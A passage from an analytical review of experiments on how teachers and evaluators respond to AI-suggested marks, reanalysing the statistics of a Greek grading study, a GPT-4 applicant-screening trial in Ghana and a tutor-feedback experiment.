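The adjustment is reasonable, because random assignment makes groups alike only on average, and any one draw can leave more strict teachers, or more mathematicians, in one of them. Correcting for such imbalances usually makes an estimate more precise, and here it narrowed the interval. But it also increased the estimate by half. Subject and county account for 0.064 of the increase, and personal characteristics for the remaining 0.036. The reported difference in leniency between the groups can't explain the increase. Teachers who saw the algorithm's label had given the sample exercise a slightly lower average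 mark, 6.5 against 6.7. Stricter teachers would be expected to leave a larger gap on the strong answer, so correcting for their strictness should have made the estimate smaller.

The published table has no significance test for the raw difference. If the standard error of that difference is about the same as that of the 0.264 estimate, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.43 and just includes zero. An effect of some size is still the best reading of the evidence, since both adjusted intervals exclude zero. But the 22% is a rough estimate, because the interval for the fully adjusted effect corresponds to a range of 8% to 36%.

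It is also a percentage of a distance, so it doesn't directly measure how many teachers accepted the suggested mark. The paper states that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand "notably more often", but the average gap alone can't show this. A difference of 0.200 could mean that an extra 7 teachers in every 100 left the 5 in place instead of giving an 8, or that every teacher corrected the mark but stopped a fifth of a mark lower.

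### How much of the gap came from the suggested mark

The suggested mark was off by three marks, so the gap divided by three is the share of the error that remained. Teachers removed about 54% of the harsh error when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 47% when they thought it came from an algorithm. Using the adjusted effect instead of the raw one lowers the algorithm figure to 44%.

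These percentages are accurate only if every teacher's mark lay between the 5 and the fair mark. A teacher who gave the strong answer a 10 overshot the fair mark of 8 by two marks, but the calculation counts this as removing a third of the error. The percentages also don't show whether teachers corrected the mark by similar amounts. The average gap would be 1.38 if 46% of them kept the 5 and the rest gave an 8, or if they all gave about 6.6.

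More importantly, the calculation is right only if the suggested mark caused the whole gap. Most of the gap appears whether the mark was labelled as AI or human, and Silicon Canals concludes that teachers "anchored hard" on the 5 whoever had set it. Goulas and colleagues also write that teachers anchor strongly on the suggested mark, citing clusters of marks at "the benchmark grade" in a plot in their supplement. A cluster at 5 would be evidence of anchoring, but they use "benchmark" to mean the fair mark, which was 8 or 2, so the teachers in those clusters had corrected the error completely.

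The paper seems to confuse the two marks in this passage. It also states that the gap in the lenient case is smallest when teachers reproduce "the low recommendation", although the recommendation was 5 and the gap is smallest at 2. The distribution of marks it describes therefore does not support its claim.

A group that saw no suggested mark would have shown whether the suggestions pulled teachers away from the fair mark. The sample exercise gives a rough idea of how such a group might have marked. Teachers' marks for it had a standard deviation of about 2.2. If unaided marks for the checklist answer varied that much around the fair mark and followed a normal distribution, the average gap would be about 1.8 without any suggestion. That is larger than either gap for the harsh suggestions and about the same as the gaps for the lenient ones. The estimate is probably too high, because the standard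 deviation pools exercises from different fields and a checklist should bring teachers' marks closer together. Still, the teachers' marks could have been some way from the fair mark even without a suggestion.

One of those reasons may be generosity. Under the colleague's label, the gap was 1.930 for the lenient error and 1.384 for the harsh one, although both suggested marks were three marks off. Silicon Canals suggests that teachers tend to push marks up, which takes them towards an 8 and away from a 2. The numbers fit a pull of about 1.66 marks towards the 5, plus a general generosity of 0.27 marks. They would also fit if teachers had no general tendency to push marks up but disliked giving a pupil 2 out of 10.

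Teachers who rejected the checklist's equal weights would also widen the gap. But random assignment should spread these teachers evenly across the AI and human labels, so they would not create a difference between the two.

The suggested mark could also have changed how much teachers thought each element was worth. A 5 for an answer with four of five elements correct makes sense if the missing element carries half the marks. A teacher might assume the algorithm was programmed with the official mark scheme and infer this weighting from its 5, but attribute a colleague's 5 to carelessness. The algorithm's label would then widen the gap through a mistaken but understandable inference. The experiment can't distinguish this from accepting the mark without thinking.

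### Whether the direction of the error matters

Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on whether its marks are too harsh or too lenient. They found a significant effect for harsh errors but not for lenient ones, which is not enough to show that the two effects differ. The estimate for lenient errors may be imprecise, and its interval, from −0.627 to 0.412, includes 0.300, the effect for harsh errors.

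The lenient interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the harsh one, although almost as many teachers saw the lenient error. Ordinary differences between teachers can hardly explain this, since they would produce so wide an interval only if nearly everyone had given the weak answer either a 2 or a 10. Most of the width probably comes from clustering the standard errors by county, which allows for teachers in the same county responding alike. It would have been reasonable to treat teachers as independent, because the computer assigned the labels one teacher at a time. If teachers were treated this way and lenient gaps had a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, the interval would run from about −0.34 to 0.12 and exclude 0.300.

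A better test is to put both kinds of error into one model and check whether the label's effect differs between them. The paper reports a statistically significant difference from such a model. The published intervals alone would suggest a weaker result. The two effects differ by 0.408, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the estimates are independent, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. A joint model can be more precise because it accounts for both kinds of error occurring in the same counties. If teachers are treated as independent, the standard error would be about 0.15 and the difference would be clearly significant. The reported result is therefore plausible, but it seems to depend on how the analysis handles the counties.

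Even if the difference is real, teachers may defer more to an algorithm when it is harsh, as the authors believe, or the algorithm's label may make them mark slightly lower whatever the suggested mark. If few teachers went past the fair mark, the label lowered the average mark by 0.200 on the strong answer and by 0.117 on the weak one. Lower marks are further from 8 and closer to 2, so the same small increase in strictness would widen the gap for harsh errors and narrow it for lenient ones. After adjustment, the reductions are 0.300 and 0.108. The difference between them, 0.192, is well within the margin of error whether or not one allows for counties.

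These explanations are hard to separate because the researchers kept the suggested mark at 5 and changed the pupil's work, so harsh errors always came with strong answers and lenient errors with weak ones. Teachers may also respond to the label differently on good work than on bad work, regardless of the error. An experiment could avoid this problem by using one answer worth 5 and suggesting a 2 to some teachers and an 8 to others. If the algorithm's label only makes teachers stricter, it should lower their marks by about the same amount in both cases. If it makes them defer to harsh marks in particular, it should lower their marks only when the suggestion is 2. The paper makes a similar proposal, recommending that future experiments vary the suggested mark and the size of the error.

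### Why the researchers made the task easy

Teachers seldom mark work on which someone has already labelled every element correct or incorrect. The researchers say they made the task easy on purpose. Teachers in both groups could see the fair mark equally easily, so a larger gap under one label should reflect reluctance to overrule that source. The researchers accept that the experiment doesn't measure how well teachers check marks in ordinary conditions, where ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might lead them to rely more on an algorithm or to judge more independently.

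This is a good defence of the comparison between labels, but it does not support the broader claim in the paper's conclusion that experts who miss visible errors are "even less likely" to detect subtler flaws in AI-written teaching material. If harder tasks can also make people more independent, as the authors allow, one can't predict how people will do on a harder task from how they did on an easy one.

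Because no pupil was going to receive the mark, teachers may also have worked quickly and not read everything on the screen. This could have made the measured effect of the label larger or smaller than in a real marking session. The label would matter more to teachers who skipped the list of correct and incorrect elements, since they had little else but the 5 to go on, but any who skipped the label could not have responded to it.

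All the suggestions in this experiment were wrong. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a later trial to test whether explanations and context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### What the researchers registered in advance

The paper describes the experiment as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) submitted the plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, on 10 December 2024, six days before the trial was due to start. The public part of the plan describes a simpler experiment with 600 teachers in two groups of 300, one told that the first grader was human and the other that it was an AI system. Its main outcome is how close the teachers' marks come to the first grader's. The published study has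 more than twice as many teachers, four groups and a different outcome, which is how far the teachers' marks are from the fair mark.

It makes little difference whether the outcome is a mark's distance from the first grader's 5 or from the fair 8. For any mark between 5 and 8, the two distances add up to three, so a label that increases one reduces the other by the same amount. The two outcomes conflict only for marks outside that range. For example, a 4 for the strong answer is one point from the first grader's mark but four points from the fair mark.

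The number of groups matters much more. Comparing all the teachers who saw one label with all those who saw the other would roughly average the harsh and lenient effects. That average, calculated from the published estimates, is about 0.10 marks, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.37. The two-group comparison in the public plan would therefore probably have found no clear effect of the label on the gap. The published finding depends on separating harsh errors from lenient ones, but the public plan refers only to "different hypothetical scenarios" without describing how they differ.

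The researchers may well have planned the separation from the start. Some of the registry's information is hidden from the public, including a field about the intervention. The sample sizes also suggest a deliberate design, because 677 teachers saw the harsh error and 662 the lenient one, each a little more than the 600 in the original plan. It looks as if the researchers ran the planned two-group experiment twice, once for each direction of error. It isn't clear from the numbers when they decided to do this, so readers would need to see the hidden fields before treating the harsh result as a confirmed prediction.

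### How the finding reached the public

Monash University, where Megalokonomou works, issued a press release titled *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, and the full headline adds "even when it's wrong". The participants were all teachers, and they rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague, so their marks are poor evidence that people trust AI more. The release also describes only the harsh errors and leaves out that the label made no detectable difference to lenient ones. EducationHQ, a news site for teachers, repeated the claim about trust. Goulas, summing up the study in the Greek newspaper To Vima, wrote that teachers were more likely to leave mistakes uncorrected when these appeared to come from an AI, but did not separate harsh mistakes from lenient ones.

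Other accounts give both results, including Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, which the same university published in August 2026, and The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* also includes Megalokonomou's warnings that the study covers one country and a single controlled task.

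Dolan's article is nevertheless wrong that teachers returned the algorithm's lenient marks to their "fair level". The mistake probably comes from the paper, in which Goulas and colleagues write that teachers override such marks and "return to the fair grade". On average, teachers' marks for the weak answer were still 1.8 away from the fair mark, a larger gap than remained after the harsh error under either label.

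## Why teachers corrected harsh AI marks less, and which teachers did

After entering their own marks, the Greek teachers used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate the ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility of the colleague or algorithm that had supposedly given the 5. Goulas and colleagues use these ratings to explain why the algorithm's label added 0.300 marks to the gap when the suggested mark was harsh. The ratings do not fit their conclusion that teachers let more of the harsh error stand because they thought the algorithm able and, to a lesser extent, responsible.

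### How mediation analysis works

Mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that passes through some measured step in between and a part that does not. Goulas and colleagues follow a method that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. Two of its regression equations are enough to divide the effect. Leaving out the adjustments for subject, county and personal characteristics, these equations for ability are

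ability rating = constant + *a* × AI + error

grading gap = constant + *c* × AI + *b* × ability rating + error

where AI is again 1 for the algorithm's label and 0 for the colleague's. The number *a* is how much higher teachers rate the algorithm's ability than the colleague's. The number *b* is how much the gap grows with each extra point of perceived ability, among teachers who saw the same label. The product *a* × *b* is the *indirect effect*, *c* is the *direct effect*, and the two add up to the label's total effect. If the algorithm's label raised ability ratings by one point, for example, and each point went with a gap 0.1 marks larger, the indirect effect would be 0.1.

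A computer assigned the labels at random, so *a* measures an effect of the label. The teachers' ratings of the grader were not randomized, so *b* may also reflect other differences between teachers who think highly of a grader and those who don't. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge this and call their mediation results suggestive.

### What the five ratings showed

The table gives the indirect effects with their 95% intervals, and the average ratings across both labels.

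| Perception | Indirect effect, harsh error | Indirect effect, lenient error | Average rating, harsh | Average rating, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.218 (0.106 to 0.329) | −0.285 (−0.394 to −0.175) | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Responsibility | 0.143 (0.026 to 0.260) | −0.302 (−0.498 to −0.106) | −0.82 | −0.47 |
| Intent | 0.057 (−0.020 to 0.135) | −0.288 (−0.453 to −0.122) | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fairness | 0.027 (−0.014 to 0.069) | −0.161 (−0.315 to −0.007) | −0.51 | −0.38 |
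| Comprehension | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.008) | −0.138 (−0.272 to −0.004) | 0.42 | 1.00 |

For harsh errors, only the paths through ability and responsibility are statistically significant. For lenient errors, all five paths are significant and negative, even though the label had no detectable overall effect. This is possible because the direct effects are so uncertain. For example, the direct effect that remains after accounting for ability is 0.112, with an interval from −0.348 to 0.572.

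The explanation for lenient errors is at least coherent. Teachers rated the algorithm lower than the colleague on every quality, so *a* is negative. Teachers who thought better of the grader left larger gaps, so *b* is positive and the product is negative. On this account, teachers corrected the algorithm's lenient mark a little more because they thought less of it.

### Did teachers think the harsh algorithm more able?

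Goulas and colleagues write that, for harsh errors, the algorithm's label was associated with higher perceived competence, which was associated with a wider gap. But elsewhere in the article, they report that teachers rated the colleague's ability above the algorithm's under both kinds of error. Dolan's article contains the same contradiction. Megalokonomou told him that teachers rated AI as less competent and less accountable than a colleague, but he also writes that teachers saw the harsh algorithm as highly able.

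If teachers rated the algorithm lower, *a* is negative, and the indirect effect of 0.218 can be positive only if *b* is negative too. Among teachers who saw the same label, those who thought the grader more able would then have corrected the harsh mark more, leaving smaller gaps, rather than deferring to a grader they respected.

Goulas and colleagues mention that the algorithm's deficit in ability was smaller for harsh errors than for lenient ones. But a smaller deficit brings *a* closer to zero and cannot make it positive.

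The article's main tables do not give *a* and *b* separately, but the averages allow a rough estimate. For lenient errors, the article reports that teachers rated the colleague's ability about 2 points higher than the algorithm's. The average across both groups was 1.03, and the groups were about the same size, so the colleague must have scored about 2.0 and the algorithm about 0.0. The article also reports that teachers' ratings of the algorithm did not change with the direction of the error, so it would have scored about 0.0 for harsh errors too. Since the average for harsh errors was 0.67, the colleague must have scored about 1.3.

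| Perceived ability | Harsh error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Algorithm | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Difference (*a*) | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Published indirect effect (*a* × *b*) | 0.218 | −0.285 |
| Implied *b* | −0.17 | 0.14 |

These figures are approximate, but the sign of *a* is hard to reverse. To match the colleague's ability rating, the algorithm's would have had to be more than 0.6 points higher for harsh errors than for lenient ones, and the paper reports no such change. Statistical adjustments that turned a tiny deficit into a tiny advantage would not explain the indirect effect of 0.218 either. The width of the published intervals suggests standard deviations of about 1.5 marks for harsh gaps and 3.2 points for ability ratings. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, the label would have had to change perceived ability by almost half a point to produce that effect.

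The remaining interpretation is that teachers thought the harsh algorithm was less able than the harsh colleague, and that a higher opinion of the grader went with a smaller gap. The study's supplementary tables of ratings by label, or its teacher-level data in the openICPSR archive, would confirm or correct this inference.

### Why ratings and marks might go together

If few teachers went past the fair mark, a teacher who rated the grader's ability one point higher gave the pupil roughly 0.15 marks more, whether the grader's error was harsh or lenient. The coefficient *b* is negative for harsh errors and positive for lenient ones because a higher mark narrows the gap on the strong answer and widens it on the weak one.

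Ordinary generosity could produce this pattern, since some people give high scores to everything, including pupils, colleagues and algorithms. Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the mark each teacher gave the sample exercise, but a single mark is a noisy measure of generosity, so much of its effect would remain in the data. If generosity explains the pattern, the indirect effect doesn't describe a mechanism. In that case, the algorithm's label lowered the ratings, and generous teachers gave both higher ratings and higher marks, but the lower ratings did not cause anyone to mark lower.

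Alternatively, seeing the algorithm's label may make teachers judge both the source and the pupil less generously. This would fit the possibility that the label makes teachers slightly stricter whatever the suggested mark. The indirect effects through ability would then lower the strong answer's mark by 0.218 and the weak answer's by 0.285. They have opposite signs in the table only because the gap is measured from 8 in one case and from 2 in the other.

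The marks could also have influenced the ratings, because teachers gave their marks first. As Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source well. If teachers justified themselves in this way, those with the largest gaps would tend to give the highest ratings, and *b* would be positive for both kinds of error. This could explain the lenient result but not a negative *b* in the harsh case, so if teachers justified themselves there too, something else outweighed the effect.

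Asking teachers for the ratings first would only let the ratings influence the marks. Goulas and colleagues propose a better solution: varying what teachers learn about the grader, such as its record of accuracy or who is accountable for its marks. If teachers randomly assigned to read that an algorithm has a good record then corrected its harsh marks less, perceived ability would be a much more convincing explanation.

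### Why 73% and 47% cannot be added

Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the harsh effect to ability and about 47% to responsibility. They get these shares by dividing 0.218 and 0.143 by the total effect of 0.300. The shares add up to 120% because, according to Silicon Canals, the paths overlap and are reported one at a time.

The published numbers support that interpretation. For each of the five perceptions, the direct and indirect effects for harsh errors add up to about 0.34. Goulas and colleagues describe the direct effects as what remains after including all the mediators, but an analysis that included all five perceptions would have a single direct effect. The results table lists five, ranging from 0.124 to 0.348, so they seem to have analyzed each perception separately.

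When two perceptions overlap and each is analysed separately, both results include the part of the effect they share, so adding them counts that part twice. If a survey asked about ability twice in slightly different words, each question might account for 73% of the effect, for a total of 146%. The Greek teachers' answers were closely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of answers move together, was about 0.90 for fairness and responsibility, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.8. For harsh errors, the average correlation among all five perceptions was about 0.64.

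The denominator of 0.300 is also questionable. The total effect in the mediation analysis is 0.34, perhaps because some teachers skipped the rating questions. Dividing by 0.34 reduces the shares to 64% and 42%, which still add up to more than 100%. And if generosity explains why ratings and marks are correlated, neither percentage measures how much of the effect the ratings caused.

### Other explanations for the harsh result

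Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. They cite *Brilliant but Cruel*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. Amabile edited *New York Times* book reviews to make them negative or positive, and participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and competent, according to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, this happened even when independent judges thought the positive review was better and more forceful. Participants also found the negative reviewers less likeable.

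The Greek teachers rated graders who made harsh errors as less able than those who made lenient ones, with average ratings of 0.67 and 1.03. This is the opposite of what Amabile's finding predicts. The other four ratings were also lower for harsh errors. Ratings of the algorithm did not change, so the drop must come from lower ratings of the harsh colleague, which is why the algorithm's deficit was smaller for harsh errors. These averages give little support to Megalokonomou's statement to Monash Business School that people read strictness in an AI as competence.

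Perhaps teachers would react more like Amabile's participants if they were marking an essay. People who read only a review cannot easily tell whether it is too severe. The Greek teachers had a checklist showing that the harsh mark was wrong, so its harshness was poor evidence of skill.

A teacher might also leave a low mark alone because she can blame the algorithm for it. Pupils and parents are more likely to complain about low marks than high ones, so being able to blame the algorithm is most useful when the suggested mark is harsh. This would explain a difference between harsh and lenient errors even if teachers didn't think the algorithm was able. But the effect should be weak when nothing is at stake, and no pupil was going to receive the marks in the Greek survey. Telling some teachers that they must explain the final mark to the pupil themselves would test this explanation, since it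 should shrink the effect of the label. The responsibility ratings can't settle the matter. Teachers rated the algorithm as less responsible than the colleague, so the indirect effect of 0.143 has the same sign problem as the one for ability.

Another possible explanation is that teachers believe machines apply rules strictly. A teacher might then infer from the algorithm's 5 that the strong answer's one incorrect element is worth half the marks, and she could infer the same about the weak answer's one correct element. If so, the algorithm's label should widen the gap for both harsh and lenient errors. The lenient estimate of −0.108 is in the opposite direction, but its interval is too wide to rule this out. If the explanation is right, telling teachers that every element is worth two marks should remove the effect.

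Goulas and colleagues take the algorithm's unchanging ratings to mean that teachers see algorithms as fixed and rule-based. Some of the teachers' answers fit this interpretation. Of the comments that expressed reservations about AI marking, three in four concerned its moral or ethical blind spots, such as its inability to allow for illness or a difficult home. But worrying that an algorithm is too rigid should, if anything, make teachers more willing to raise its harsh marks.

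The effect may come from the colleague's label rather than the algorithm's, since comparing the two cannot show which one changed the teachers' behaviour. Perhaps teachers treated the algorithm's 5 as they would have treated any 5, and were unusually willing to overrule a harsh colleague. The fall in the colleague's ratings gives this some support, but it can't be the whole explanation, because teachers still rated the harsh colleague's ability about 1.3 points above the algorithm's. They would also have to object more to harshness from a person, perhaps because they expect a colleague to give pupils the benefit of the doubt.

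To test this, researchers could show a third group the same mark of 5 without naming a source. If teachers were reacting to the colleague, this group should leave about the same gap as the teachers who saw the algorithm's label. If they were deferring to the algorithm, the gap should be closer to that of the teachers who saw the colleague's label. The later trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in 2025 won't answer the question, because it compares teachers who see no suggestion with teachers who see an AI suggestion, with or without an explanation, and no teacher sees a colleague's mark.

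### Which teachers showed the effect

The researchers also estimated the label's effect within groups of teachers. For harsh errors, the algorithm's label added a statistically significant 0.463 marks to the gap for teachers under 51, 0.442 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 for humanities teachers and 0.486 for those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The estimates were small and not distinguishable from zero for older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. For lenient errors, the label had no significant effect in any group.

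Monash Business School reports that younger, more qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The estimates do not show this, because each one compares the gaps under the two labels within one group, and finding out who corrects AI marks least requires comparing the groups' gaps under the algorithm's label. Suppose younger teachers left a gap of 1.1 under the colleague's label and 1.5 under the algorithm's, while older teachers left 1.7 under both. The label would affect only the younger teachers, but they would still correct the algorithm's harsh mark more than the older teachers would.

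As with harsh and lenient errors, a significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the effect differs between them. If the label adds 0.40 marks in one group and 0.20 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.15, only the first estimate is significant. But the difference between the estimates is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.21, so it could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for a difference between younger and older teachers, for example, appears weak. The overall effect was 0.300, and the effect for teachers under 51 was 0.463. If half the teachers who saw the harsh error were under 51, the effect for the older half was about 0.14. The difference between the two groups is then about 0.33, with a standard error of roughly 0.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. This calculation ignores the teachers who did not give their age.

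The proper test adds an interaction term to the model, which estimates how much the label's effect differs between two groups. Goulas and colleagues ran such tests and found no significant difference between men (0.394) and women (0.260). They describe the other results only in general terms, writing that the estimates suggest differences but that readers should be cautious because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. The interaction terms and their intervals are better evidence than overlap, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap slightly.

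The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The article mentions nine characteristics, including school location, teaching experience and study abroad. Even if none of them made any difference, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. The public part of Goulas and Megalokonomou's registered plan doesn't name any of these groups, so it doesn't show which comparisons they intended to make. The four significant results also aren't separate confirmations, because many teachers probably belong to several of the groups.

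The group names can also mislead. The "younger" teachers were those below the sample's median age, and many of them must have been in their forties. The median for technological literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so a fairly confident teacher who rated herself 3 was still below the median.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers deferred more because marking in their subjects involves more judgement. But the checklist had already labelled each element correct or incorrect, which left teachers little to judge. One teacher said AI is "fair and accurate in science subjects" but not good at grading in the humanities. If most teachers thought so, science teachers should have deferred more than humanities teachers.

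A simpler explanation may be that some teachers were less familiar with the subject they were marking. The humanities group included teachers of theology, art, sociology and economics, while the exercises covered only mathematics, science, Ancient Greek and Modern Greek. The researchers describe the exercises as matched to each teacher's field, but a theology or economics teacher was presumably marking work outside her own subject. She would have had less reason to trust her own judgment of the answer than a mathematician marking mathematics.

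## Graders who see AI suggestions compared with graders who do not

Every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a suggested 5, so nobody knows what marks they would have given without it. Other researchers have compared people who see an AI's suggestion with people who work alone, or have recorded each person's own mark before showing the suggestion. Few of their participants were schoolteachers marking pupils' work, and none of these researchers compared the effect of an AI's mark with the effect of the same mark from a colleague.

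### An experiment with job applications in Ghana

The best evidence on how far people move towards an AI's mark comes from a Ghanaian non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, 2025) added OpenAI's GPT-4 to the first stage of the non-profit's selection process. Each of 697 applicants had answered six essay questions. Evaluators, who were staff or former fellows, marked each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Applicants who scored at least 18 out of 30 could attend an in-person assessment.

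The researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures:

- an evaluator's marks alone decided whether the applicant went through (194 applications);
- an evaluator marked an answer, then saw GPT-4's mark beside the answer and rubric, and entered a final mark (328 applications);
- GPT-4's marks alone decided (175 applications).

In half of the assisted applications, the evaluator also saw GPT-4's written rationale for its mark. Evaluators also marked the third group, without help, so the researchers had a human mark and a GPT-4 mark for all 4,182 answers.

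Individual answers have no agreed correct mark. When two evaluators independently marked the same answers, they agreed on only 44% of them. GPT-4's mark matched the evaluator's first mark on 36% of answers, was higher on 56% and lower on 8%, and averaged 0.71 marks higher. The experiment therefore shows how evaluators respond to suggestions above or below their first mark, but not how they respond to correct or incorrect ones.

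### How far the evaluators moved

When evaluators' first marks differed from GPT-4's, their final marks still differed in 81% of cases. Evaluators changed their marks in 28.5% of these cases, usually by one point. The table separates the cases by direction. The average distances come from the published grid of first marks, and the last two rows are calculated from the other figures.

| | GPT-4's mark was higher | GPT-4's mark was lower |
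|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the evaluator's first mark | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Share of cases in which the evaluator changed the mark | 23% | 62% |
| Average size of a change | 1.10 up | 1.17 down |
| Share of cases in which the final mark still differed from GPT-4's | 87% | 45% |
| Implied weight of advice | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Implied weight after allowing for GPT-4's generosity | 0.35 | 0.39 |

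The implied weight is the share of marks changed times the average change, divided by the average distance. For higher suggestions, it is 0.23 × 1.10 / 1.44, or about 0.18. Across all disagreements, it is a little under a quarter.

Evaluators seem much more willing to accept a low mark from GPT-4 than a high one. This resembles the Greek result, where the AI label widened the gap only for harsh errors, but the evaluators may just have learned that GPT-4 was generous. If an adviser usually gives 0.71 marks more than an evaluator, a suggestion one point above the evaluator's mark is only about 0.3 points higher than expected, while a suggestion one point below is about 1.7 points lower than expected. When distance is measured from the expected mark, it averages 0.73 for higher suggestions and 1.86 for lower ones, and the weights evaluators give to the two kinds of suggestion become almost equal.

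These corrected weights are also close to the 37% that people give human advisers described neutrally. The correction assumes that evaluators had noticed how generous GPT-4 was. It also predicts that they would sometimes lower a mark that GPT-4 had agreed with, but they changed such marks in only 10 cases. However, the predicted reduction is about a quarter of a mark, which would usually round to zero on a five-point scale.

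### Whether evaluators should have followed GPT-4 more

The in-person assessment is one way to judge the marks. It lasted a day and consisted of a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. The assessors had not marked the candidates' applications and did not know which procedure each candidate had passed. Candidates who averaged at least 50 out of 100 received an offer.

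| | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 18 points or more | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Applicants who attended the assessment | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Applicants who received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Applicants who accepted an offer | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |
| Offers as a share of those who attended | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Correlation of application total with assessment result | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

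After adjustment for differences between the applications, the share of applicants who received offers was 17.4 percentage points higher with GPT-4 alone than with evaluators alone. Giving evaluators GPT-4's marks raised the share by 4.9 points compared with evaluators alone, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 12.3. Awuah and colleagues conclude that assistance did not significantly improve the outcome because evaluators so often overrode the suggestions, but the interval is still compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

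Most of GPT-4's advantage came from sending more candidates on to the assessment. The unadjusted difference in offers between GPT-4 alone and evaluators alone is 18.3 points. The difference would still have been about 14 points if GPT-4's candidates had succeeded at the assessment only as often as the evaluators' candidates. An organisation could get much of this gain without AI by lowering its pass mark.

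Awuah and colleagues reply that GPT-4 also ranked applicants better. Among roughly the top 50 applicants in each procedure, offers were 17.4 percentage points more common under GPT-4 alone than under evaluators alone. The difference was 37.5 points for the top 10, but this estimate is very imprecise because it is based on fewer applicants. GPT-4 alone was not significantly better than evaluators with GPT-4 in either comparison.

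Another of their analyses helps estimate how much weight evaluators should have given GPT-4's marks. For the 247 people who attended the assessment, the researchers predicted the result from both the evaluator's first total and GPT-4's total. An extra point from the evaluator was associated with 0.363 extra points at the assessment, and an extra point from GPT-4 with 0.779. The best combination of the two would therefore give GPT-4 a weight of 0.779 / (0.363 + 0.779), or about 0.68. With more adjustments, it is 0.59. The evaluators' corrected weights of 0.35 and 0.39 look low by comparison, which suggests under-reliance. But the difference between the two coefficients could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), so a weight of 0.5 or somewhat less is also plausible.

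An in-person assessment is also a debatable standard for judging essay marks, because an evaluator could apply the rubric perfectly and still predict badly who would teach a good mock lesson. The organisation left posts unfilled when it found too few strong candidates, so rejecting a good applicant could leave a post empty, while the assessment day could screen out a weak applicant whom GPT-4 had marked too generously. Schools often have no later stage at which someone can correct a mark.

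### Essays that applicants wrote with chatbots

Applicants had access to chatbots too, and evaluators followed GPT-4's marks less often on answers that detection software classified as AI-generated. The software classified 45% of the answers this way, but none from the previous year, before ChatGPT existed. The rubric did not tell evaluators to penalise AI-generated answers. Their final mark differed from GPT-4's on 50% of the other answers and on about 8 percentage points more of those classified as AI-generated.

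The assessment results do not support the idea that evaluators knew something GPT-4 had ignored, though they may have thought so. When GPT-4 alone chose whom to invite, about 43% of applicants with AI-generated applications received offers, compared with about 37% of the rest. When evaluators chose with GPT-4's help, the figures were about 16% and 29%.

Evaluators also became more independent as they worked. For answers applicants wrote themselves, evaluators changed 37% of the disputed marks in the first third of the applications they evaluated and about 24% in the last third. Part of this fall may reflect differences between the applications, because the fall is no longer statistically clear after adjustment. Still, there is no sign here that evaluators checked GPT-4's marks less as they got used to them.

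### Correct and incorrect suggestions

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled how often the AI was right. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to judge whether short messages of praise from a tutor to a pupil were effective. Two experienced tutors had already determined the correct answers, with a learning scientist settling their disagreements.

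Every participant judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: no suggestion, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with written reasoning, the verdict with the relevant words highlighted in the message, and the verdict with both. In each condition, GPT-4 had judged 16 messages correctly and 4 incorrectly. The first column of results shows participants' error rate on the messages GPT-4 judged correctly, and the second shows their error rate on those it misjudged. Each cell gives the tutors' figure followed by the non-tutors'.

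| What participants saw | Errors when GPT-4 was right | Errors when GPT-4 was wrong | Overall accuracy | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 25.1% / 22.3% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 69.6% / 71.4% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict alone | 20.6% / 13.4% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 70.3% / 74.2% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and reasoning | 15.6% / 11.5% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 72.6% / 74.8% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 20.2% / 9.9% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 70.7% / 76.2% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
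| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 16.0% / 8.3% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 72.9% / 76.8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Chen and colleagues use the outcome-graded test, by which tutors who saw the verdict alone over-relied on 66% of its mistakes. But tutors who saw no suggestion were wrong about the same kind of message 52% of the time, so seeing the wrong verdict accounts for only about 14 percentage points of the tutors' error rate and about 22 points of the non-tutors'.

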